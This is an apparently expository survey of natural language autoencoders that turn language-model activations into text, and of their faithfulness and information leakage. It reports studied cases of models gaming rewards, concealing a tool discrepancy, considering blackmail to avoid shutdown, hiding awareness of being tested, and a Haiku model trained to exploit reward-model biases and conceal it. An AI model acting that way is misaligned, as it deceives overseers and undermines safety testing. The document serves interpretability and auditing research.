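Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the verbalizer and reconstructor a warm start because they can't start as plain copies of the target. The target had never had an activation inserted among its input tokens, and a verbalizer copied from it produced nonsense. For the warm start, the researchers cut texts off at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 read each text and summarized the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what came next. For a text on Korean history that stopped at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the next words must complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

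Opus saw the text but not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about what the target had computed. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries' format of short paragraphs with bold headings lasted through all later training, and less visible features may have lasted too.

After the warm start, the two models train at the same time. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor makes an estimate from each. The reconstructor then adjusts its own numbers to bring the estimates closer to the original. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning (GRPO, in the versions for open models), and its reward for a description is

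r = −log ‖h − ĥ‖.

Suppose four descriptions of one activation lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. With the logarithm, halving the error raises the reward by the same amount that doubling it lowers the reward, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the reward were minus the error, they would be about 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61, and avoiding the worst description would matter more than finding the best. The researchers no longer think the logarithm is necessary. In informal experiments, training without it was slower but produced better writing at the same FVE.

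A Kullback–Leibler penalty discourages odd language, as it does in the language bottleneck model. Here it measures how far the verbalizer has moved since the warm start, so it pulls the descriptions towards Claude's style of summary. The reconstruction error alone doesn't favour readable text. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even though FVE went up.

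Each doubling of the number of training steps raised FVE by roughly the same amount. The versions for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ended at 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

The researchers also ran five tests of whether descriptions contain information that the activations should hold, such as a user's occupation. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though on one test Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. Meanwhile, the quality of the writing declined steadily, which is unsurprising because the reward doesn't depend on it. Later evaluations include *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which rebuilt the method on the smaller model Qwen3-8B.

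### A decoder that learns with the encoder

Both this method and the language bottleneck model keep one model frozen, but not the same one.

| | Language bottleneck model (main run) | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| The text describes | A student | One activation of a language model |
| Frozen | The decoder | The target model, which is neither encoder nor decoder |
| Trained | The encoder | The encoder and the decoder together |
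| The decoder must produce | The student's answers to new questions | The activation that the encoder received |
| The penalty keeps the encoder close to | The original model | Its own state after the warm start |

Freezing the target keeps its activations the same while the verbalizer and reconstructor learn to describe them, but those two models can still adapt to each other. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that jointly trained pairs developed private codes in an artificial test, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code when they paraphrased or translated their descriptions.

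The design also allows a shortcut that a student's summary doesn't. The target computed the activation by reading a text, and the reconstructor began as a copy of the target's early layers. A description that quoted the text would therefore let the reconstructor recompute something close to the activation, without anyone learning what the activation represents. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system, points out in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* that the reward favours any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on activations from texts longer than the descriptions, so the token limit prevents a description from quoting the whole text, but their descriptions sometimes quote sentences from it.

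More often, the text gets the situation right but the details wrong. In one of Chalnev's examples, the target was reading about Alice giving apples to Bob, and the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. A verbalizer that recognises the situation can also add its own reasoning. If the activation is taken while the target is partway through a sum, the verbalizer might guess what the sum is, solve it and include the answer, even though the target hadn't yet computed it.

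### Changing a rhyme

Nobody knows what an activation really means, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested descriptions of activations by their consequences. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it added a line about "a starving rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit many times, which suggests that Opus had chosen the rhyme before writing the second line.

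To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, ĥ₁ and ĥ₂. The difference, Δ = ĥ₂ − ĥ₁, is a direction that should lead from rabbits to mice. They then pushed the target's activation at the line break in that direction:

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖,

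where α sets the size of the push relative to the activation. From α = 0.5 upwards, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

So the words in the description correspond to a direction that affects what Opus writes. The result is weaker evidence that Opus had planned "rabbit" at that point. As the researchers acknowledge, a strong enough push towards mice might make a model write about mice whether or not it had planned a rhyme, and this push was strong, at half the length of the activation. They also tried replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, and Opus's rhyme didn't change. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the choice of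 layer may partly explain why it failed on Opus.

In another experiment, the edit did not contain the desired word. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number and included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random push. They conclude that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number.

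Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the push works like an extra line in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state would then affect the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards some output rather than a belief. The behaviour also varied with the size of the reward in the code, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

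### Tracing the Russian replies

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its Russian answer, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers counted mentions of languages in five such conversations, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions kept mentioning the language of the coming reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

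The descriptions suggested that Opus had become fixated on the user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers still in the original language. They searched the training data and found examples like this.

This is good evidence that the descriptions were useful, because they prompted a specific guess that the training data independently confirmed. But they don't show whether Opus represented the user as Russian or was only preparing to answer in Russian. The faulty examples could have taught it either, and the descriptions would have mentioned Russian in both cases. Retraining without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the problem. One success also doesn't show how often the descriptions suggest wrong guesses.

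In another case, Opus had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it had worked out in advance. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal component contributed to an output, independently showed the same thing, with a component for "ends with 91" active while Opus was still reading the problem. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers think that it registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

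### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than usual. In one test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and its reasoning didn't mention a test. But a description of one of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

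There is no record of Opus's beliefs to check the descriptions against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to make Opus more or less suspicious of being tested, and measured whether the descriptions changed accordingly. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so they described only 50 sampled tokens from each response. A grading model checked the 50 descriptions for signs that Opus suspected a test. The researchers counted a response as suspicious if even one description showed such signs. The grading model agreed with two of them on 97% of 186 descriptions.

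Anthropic first compared tests with real use. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of responses counted as suspicious, and on 7 of those 10, Opus never expressed suspicion in writing. Anthropic reported rates of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with under 1% for ordinary conversations on its website.

They then steered Opus towards or away from the idea that it was in a test, by adding or subtracting the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a similar prompt that didn't. The measured rate rose or fell as expected on all six tests they tried. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. For instance, a formal chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all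 eleven, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

Together, these results make it unlikely that the descriptions mention tests at random. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, an activation that represents "artificial prompt" or "benchmark format" would respond to the same changes, even if the model had no belief about being in a test. Some descriptions named the benchmark, which suggests that Opus had at least recognised the format. The steering experiment avoids the format problem because the test questions stayed the same. However, the researchers added the idea of a test to every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. The result shows that the verbalizer can report this idea when it has been added, but not what the verbalizer picks up in an ordinary run.

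The percentages also depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled. With 50 tokens per response, if 0.1% of descriptions contained a stray mention of a test, and these mentions were independent, then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of responses would count as suspicious. If 0.6% of descriptions did, the rate would be 26%. The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons. It can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, it found less suspicion than Opus expressed in its own writing. This was partly because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant sentence, but even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion.

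### Finding a hidden motive

An auditing benchmark tested whether the descriptions help somebody who doesn't know what to look for. The audited model was a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models.

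Without access to the training data, auditors won 12 to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other tools for inspecting the model's internals. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the descriptions of its activations then mentioned "known reward model biases". The descriptions helped auditors connect a behaviour with its cause, but didn't help them find significantly more of the odd behaviours. When auditors could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no benefit.

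A rise from under 3% to 12–15% is substantial for such a difficult task, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. They also had help they might lack with an ordinary model, because the researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found a component for reward-model bias. When the researchers used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

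It is also unclear whether the knowledge came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. It might have recognised only the chocolate from the activation and supplied the link to reward models from what it had already learned. If so, the description would still give an auditor a useful clue, but it wouldn't show that the misbehaving model was using this knowledge while it wrote the recipe.

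### Which claims tend to be true

Descriptions contain many false statements. The one for the carrot couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. To find out which claims deserve more trust, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts. Haiku 4.5 then extracted claims about the text from each description and judged whether the text supported them.

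Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. A description of an activation from a text on Korean history might correctly identify the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty, but name a source that the text didn't mention. Most false claims were still related to the text. The false details may come partly from the warm start, because the instructions for Claude's summaries encouraged it to include examples from the text. The verbalizer learned to write such examples too, but it has only one activation to work from, which may not contain the exact words.

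The researchers also described each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims in the final description were more often true if they also appeared in earlier ones. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because all ten descriptions come from the same verbalizer and the same text. A mistake that the verbalizer tends to make about this sort of text could also recur.

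They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to identify individual falsehoods reliably. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though false claims contributed less to the reconstruction. This is probably because a wrong but related name still helps. For example, naming the wrong Korean king still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reward gives credit for this closeness rather than for truth.

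The researchers read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur. They established both rules on claims about the input text, which they could check by reading it. Both rules would favour a claim like "Opus suspects a test", which is a theme and may well recur, but nobody has shown that the rules work for claims about what a model is thinking.

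## Does a better reconstruction mean a more faithful description?

A better reconstruction does not necessarily mean a more faithful description. The score of a natural language autoencoder measures how closely the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good score shows only that the description identifies the activation, and that the description could still be wrong about what the activation does.

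They give the example of a description with two parts. The first part links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be all that the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the second wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, for instance that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would matter only as far as the new words moved the reconstruction. If ĥ(d) is the activation rebuilt from description d, and

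‖h − ĥ(d₁)‖ = ‖h − ĥ(d₂)‖,

then d₁ and d₂ earn the same reward, whichever of them is true. False claims about Nora that predict the same answers as true ones escape the reward in the same way.

An experiment on the model can separate such claims. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a component for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". They replaced that component with one for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the Texas component had played no part in the answer, the swap would not have changed the answer.

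A verbalizer could evidently get a high score by quoting the original text instead of writing a description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.64. The autoencoders for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8 with full descriptions, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

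### What the steering experiments add

In the steering experiments, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions changed which numbers Opus 4.6 chose, so those words did affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that it doesn't answer the objection, because the evidence came from Opus's behaviour after steering, and a false description that led to the same activation would have had just as high a reconstruction score.

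The reply seems right, and the experiments have a further weakness. The reconstructor can turn any text about penalties into a direction, and pushing Opus in that direction might produce odd numbers even if the verbalizer had misdescribed the activation. A useful control would build a direction in the same way from two made-up descriptions. If it steered Opus equally well, the experiment would provide little evidence about the verbalizer. The results do support shared meaning, since the edited words affected Opus roughly as a human reader would expect.

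### Informative descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) scored descriptions separately for usefulness, truth and writing quality. They used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for all three judges. The first judge read only the description and answered multiple-choice questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense. The second compared each claim in the description with the text. The third read only the description and counted defects such as repetition and contradictions.

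The table shows results for the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models.

| Target model | Text properties identified | True continuation picked from ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One example shows how a description can be both informative and wrong. The original text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave several incorrect real names, including "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could still tell that the text was about somebody's real name, and "Ellzell" ends like "Grizzell", but anyone who wanted the name itself would be misled.

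Many of the questions need only the gist of a text, so Lek and colleagues added a harder test with pairs of similar texts. For "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", the judge has to work out from a description who lent the book. Guessing would give the right answer a probability of 50%. Their logarithmic scores convert to a typical probability of 60 to 67% after the warm start and 68 to 82% late in training. So training adds specific information, though often not enough to settle the question.

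The second judge skipped claims about hidden computation, so the high error rates apply only to claims about the text. "Unsupported" also covers claims that the text neither states nor implies, some of which may be true.

### Does training make the claims less accurate?

Lek and colleagues also used the original method to train new autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. An index of confabulation rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 respectively. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the index gives equal weight to writing defects and any two quantities that drift upwards during training will be correlated. But unsupported claims also became more common when counted separately.

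Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate of false claims. Nobody has established why the results differ. The original study used Claude models as targets and allowed descriptions of up to 500 tokens, compared with 150 in Lek and colleagues' study. It also had Claude write the warm-start summaries and judge the claims, whereas Lek and colleagues used Qwen3.6 for the summaries and DeepSeek for the judging.

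The target model and the length of the descriptions are more likely explanations than the choice of judge and summary writer. An experiment that Lek and colleagues cite used Claude for both, with Anthropic's released code, and the share of claims rated true on Qwen2.5-7B still fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. The two largest targets in the table also have the lowest error rates, but a proper test would change one factor at a time.

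### Starting from false guesses

In the same experiment, the researchers tested how much the warm start matters. In one version, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text instead of its usual sensible guesses. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Claims rated true after training |
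|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended with almost the same reconstruction score, but one made about ten times as many true claims. This is direct evidence that the score is a poor guide to truth. But it comes from one fairly small model, and Claude's false statements nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. That word probably accounted for much of the score, because an autoencoder whose warm start described only the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67.

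Training did remove some falsehoods. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. The sentence took up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. Training would not remove a false claim for this reason if the claim helped distinguish activations.

### Information that squared error ignores

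Lek and colleagues also identify useful information that the usual reward doesn't measure. Suppose activations come in only four kinds, all equally common: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, which is one bit of information, but it doesn't improve the reconstruction score.

Without a description, the reconstructor might guess "right". Its squared error is then 0, 4, 2 or 2, depending on the activation, and the average is 2. If it knows that the activation is horizontal and guesses "right", the error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is still 2. No other guess does better. For activations and guesses of length 1, the smallest possible average error is

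2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Right and left cancel out, as do all four directions together, so μ is zero in both cases.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description together with a noisy copy of the activation,

x = a h + b ε,

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. The reconstructor has to remove the noise, and the verbalizer's reward depends on how well it does this across many noise levels.

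Suppose the true activation is "right", the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal, and the noisy copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5). That is almost as close to "up" as to "right". Without a description, the best estimate is a compromise between them, about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out "up", so the best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0). The squared error falls below 0.01, so using the word is now rewarded.

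The example doesn't explain why false claims become more common. A verbalizer could also avoid the problem by writing "right", which the ordinary reward favours. Flow-NLA doesn't check claims against the text, so Lek and colleagues had to test experimentally whether it reduces confabulation. The table compares the original method with Flow-NLA.

| Target model | Text properties identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
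|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% → 80.3% | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% → 83.8% | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | 77.5% → 78.4% | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 |

With Flow-NLA, the descriptions stayed about as informative and became more accurate and easier to read, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevented the increase in unsupported claims that the original method causes during training. The new reward may not account for all of the improvement, because Flow-NLA also scores descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors, which the original method doesn't do.

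### Rewarding true claims

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tries a more direct remedy. After 500 ordinary training steps, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the original text and four possible continuations, then gives each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The new reward is

r + 0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4,

where r is the reconstruction reward. The added term looks tiny, but the researchers chose its size so that it causes about half of the variation in the total. Another 50 steps with this reward made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. The only clear cost was that the descriptions became worse at naming concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

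Using this reward for accuracy throughout training worked less well, because the descriptions became vague. For example, one text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary description wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola. The description produced after training with the reward throughout mentioned an academic event, probably at a university, which was accurate but less informative.

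Opus is told not to reward or penalize claims about the model's inner state, because it can't check them. The reward therefore improves the part of a description that identifies the activation, but doesn't test the part that explains it. It could also make unchecked explanations more persuasive, because the rest of the description would be correct.

Longer training isn't a reliable remedy either. Scores on all the paper's tests improved during the first 100 steps, but two later declined while reconstruction kept improving. One of these tests measured whether descriptions revealed a book's historical period, and the other measured whether they revealed a plausible method for solving a maths problem. The researchers suggest that descriptions may lose details useful to an auditor as they gain details that help reconstruction more.

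### The target's knowledge or the describer's

Even a true description may come from what the describing model learned in training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT, which also use a language model to put activations into words. On questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT was right 64% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B. The same model did equally well when given only the text, so good results on these questions don't show that a method extracts any information from the activations beyond what is in the text.

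Li and colleagues then trained a target model on biographies of invented people. Describers that weren't trained on the biographies got every question about these people wrong. The researchers also tested a describer that was trained on the biographies with a target that wasn't. LIT's answers matched the biographies 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when both models were trained on them. Guessing would score at least 10%, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. The describer was apparently presenting information from its own training as if it came from the target.

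These experiments didn't include natural language autoencoders, but the same doubt applies to the autoencoder that helped auditors find Haiku 3.5's hidden motive, because its verbalizer started as a copy of the target model.

A test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* avoids this problem. The targets were versions of Qwen3-8B that had learned to keep a secret word, such as "moon". The verbalizer came from the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which had not learned the word. Its descriptions of the activation at the start of a reply still sometimes revealed the word, and did so more often as training went on. This is good evidence that the descriptions draw on the activations. But "moon" is a familiar concept, and a verbalizer may do worse with a fact that only the target has learned, like those in the invented biographies.

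Another test gives the method more limited support. Qwen3-8B had to identify a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language or a book's historical period. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. So the descriptions can bring out information that the model fails to report when asked. But some of the improvement may come from the verbalizer's own inferences, because it learned in training to pick out features of a text. Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read only the text, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions for this task.

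### Predicting the effect of an edit

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict when that behaviour would change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using mistakes and oddities that arose without special training. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the original autoencoders.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program with a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It wrote that the function would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The names evidently misled it, because it made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

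The researchers collected 1,294 test items for Gemma, each pairing a behaviour with an edit to the prompt. Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the edit would make a large difference. It could also request autoencoder descriptions at up to 160 positions in the transcript. Its AUC was 0.012 lower with the descriptions, a difference small enough to be chance. The result was similar with a second target model and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. Sparse autoencoders and activation oracles didn't help either.

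The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour. But among the items where the edit mattered, they stated that one caused the other only 0.6% of the time. This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction well, since the descriptions identified the relevant concepts without explaining how they were connected.

It also helps explain why autoencoders did better at finding Haiku 3.5's hidden motive. In that benchmark, a mention of reward models stood out because nothing in the prompt suggested it. For ordinary behaviour, the cause is often in the prompt, so an auditor learns nothing new from a description that mentions it. The test may therefore underrate autoencoders for problems such as unspoken suspicion of a test, where the transcript contains less evidence. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the result a bad sign for those harder cases.

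Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the descriptions mainly as a source of hypotheses. To see how much they add in that role, Karvonen and colleagues took four case studies from the original paper, including the Russian replies, and asked Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 to guess the causes from a summary of the behaviour. In each case study, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But the people who wrote the summaries already knew the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess. An investigator with three guesses still has to choose among them, and the descriptions can help by pointing to one.

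Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the identifying and explaining parts of a description separately, and labelling each explanation a hypothesis until an experiment on the model has tested it. They would also treat the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum for uncheckable ones. For the four released autoencoders, that would mean assuming that at least three quarters of the explanations are wrong. The warning is sensible, but the true error rate for explanations could be lower, because an explanation can be a broad claim about themes, and such claims are more often right than claims about details.

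## Can the text carry information that its words do not state?

A false claim in a description can be a mistake, but it can also help a decoder that has learned which inputs the encoder tends to write it for. Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem called leakage, in which a score labelled as one concept also contains information about something else, and the predictor uses it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that recognises men partly because its score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team.

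### Leakage without joint training

Leakage can happen even when the two halves of a system are trained separately, so that training cannot adjust the concept scores to help the predictor. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took images of handwritten digits, left out every 4 and 5, and trained a network to output the probabilities that a digit was a 4 and that it was a 5. The correct answer was always no. They then trained a second network to predict from these two probabilities whether the digit was odd. Without leakage, it would have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

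Some digits look slightly more like a 4 than others do, so small differences in probability carry rough information about a digit's shape. The second network can use that information to infer the likely digit. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even scores for randomly defined concepts leaked information, and that the leakage grew as they added more concepts.

Leakage gets worse when the list lacks a concept that the prediction needs. In another experiment, the system had to predict whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but its concepts covered only the first two numbers. Those two settle the answer unless exactly one of them is positive. In that case, which occurs half the time, the answer depends on the third number. A predictor that knows only the true values of the two concepts therefore can't rank a pair of cases when both depend on the third number, which happens for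 a quarter of pairs. Its AUC is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. The jointly trained system reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third number.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this kind of surplus, the accuracy above the best that the true concept values allow. For the digits it is 19 percentage points. But this measure misses leakage in a system whose concepts are already sufficient for the task. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore compare information directly. Their main score for concept i is

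CTLᵢ = max(0, [ I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y) ] / H(y)),

where ĉᵢ is the model's score for the concept, cᵢ is its true value, y is what the system has to predict, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about y. It is zero if the model's score holds no more information about y than the true value does.

Ordinary accuracy figures can hide the problem. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both identified the concepts correctly more than 99% of the time and had about 99% accuracy on the final task. When the researchers replaced the models' concept scores with the true values, one model was as accurate as a predictor trained on the true values, but the other was 30 points less accurate, because its predictor had been relying on information in the scores other than the concepts.

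*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average CTL scores for four designs. The ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.05, and two designs with richer representations of each concept scored 0.10 and 0.11. On a balanced yes-or-no question, raising accuracy from chance to 69% requires information that removes at least 0.11 of the total uncertainty. The fourth design scored almost zero, but only because it predicts from the image and doesn't use its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the predictor depends on the concepts.

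Leakage matters most when somebody tries to correct the system. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode spread in its score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the predictor uses. Havasi and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that leakage can make corrections unpredictable.

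*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every score to yes or no before the predictor receives it. Parisini and colleagues found essentially no leakage in models that used rounded scores and trained their two halves separately. But Mahinpei and colleagues caution that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can still reveal a surprising amount about simple images.

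Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers are too hostile to leakage. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a system without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles unless another score carries that information. The paper argues that a system with this leakage can still respond well to corrections, if training also rewards it for correct predictions from corrected concepts. This defence is reasonable when accuracy is the main aim, but weaker for a summary of a pupil, because a teacher reads the summary to decide what to teach and can't use information that only the decoder can extract.

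### How much fits into the wording

Free text has no obvious equivalent of rounding, which leaves a lot of room for extra information. Suppose a report on Nora contains ten places where two phrases fit equally well, such as "struggles with" and "finds hard". Those choices can carry ten bits. If the report can cover five skills in any order, the order can carry another log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. The total of about 16.9 bits is enough to grade each skill on an eight-level scale, which takes 15 bits, without changing what the teacher would understand from the report. Emphasis, repetition and length can carry still more.

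Write M for what a human reader would learn from the summary S, and W for the remaining choices of wording. The information in the summary about Nora's future answers then splits in two:

I(Y;S) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;W|M).

The second term is what the text carries without stating it. In practice nobody can separate M from W exactly, since "struggles" and "often fails" don't mean quite the same thing. But the formula still shows why a good prediction score can't establish whether the text carries unstated information, since the score reflects both terms.

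*Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines a similar quantity for explanations that select parts of an input. Such an explanation "encodes" if it predicts better than the selected content should allow. The paper identifies this surplus through conditional dependence, as the second term does here. It also reports that explanations written by a language model for one task encoded in this sense.

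*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives a striking example using L2X, a method in which one network selects the important pixels of an image and another, trained alongside it, predicts from those pixels only. L2X identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy when it was allowed to select only one pixel. The pixel's position can reveal the digit even though its brightness can't. An image has 784 pixels, so the choice of one can carry up to 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3. The first network had evidently classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

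To expose this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on randomly selected pixels, so it could not learn what the positions meant. Its accuracy on L2X's selections was 11.4%, about the same as guessing. Its random selections usually contained about half the image, so it had little practice with single pixels, but even a perfect evaluator could not have got near 96%. They also warn against retraining an evaluator on the selections themselves, as an older test does, because the new evaluator can learn the code.

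A selector can also leave out the fact that mattered most. In one of their examples, doctors predict whether a patient with chest pain will die. If a blood test for heart damage is abnormal, the doctors need a heart scan to make the prediction. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could show only the heart scan. The predictor would learn from this choice that the blood test was abnormal, but the explanation wouldn't include the blood test. Similarly, if a summary of a pupil discusses subtraction only when the pupil is bad at it, bringing up subtraction could convey that weakness without stating it.

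### Private codes in invented stories

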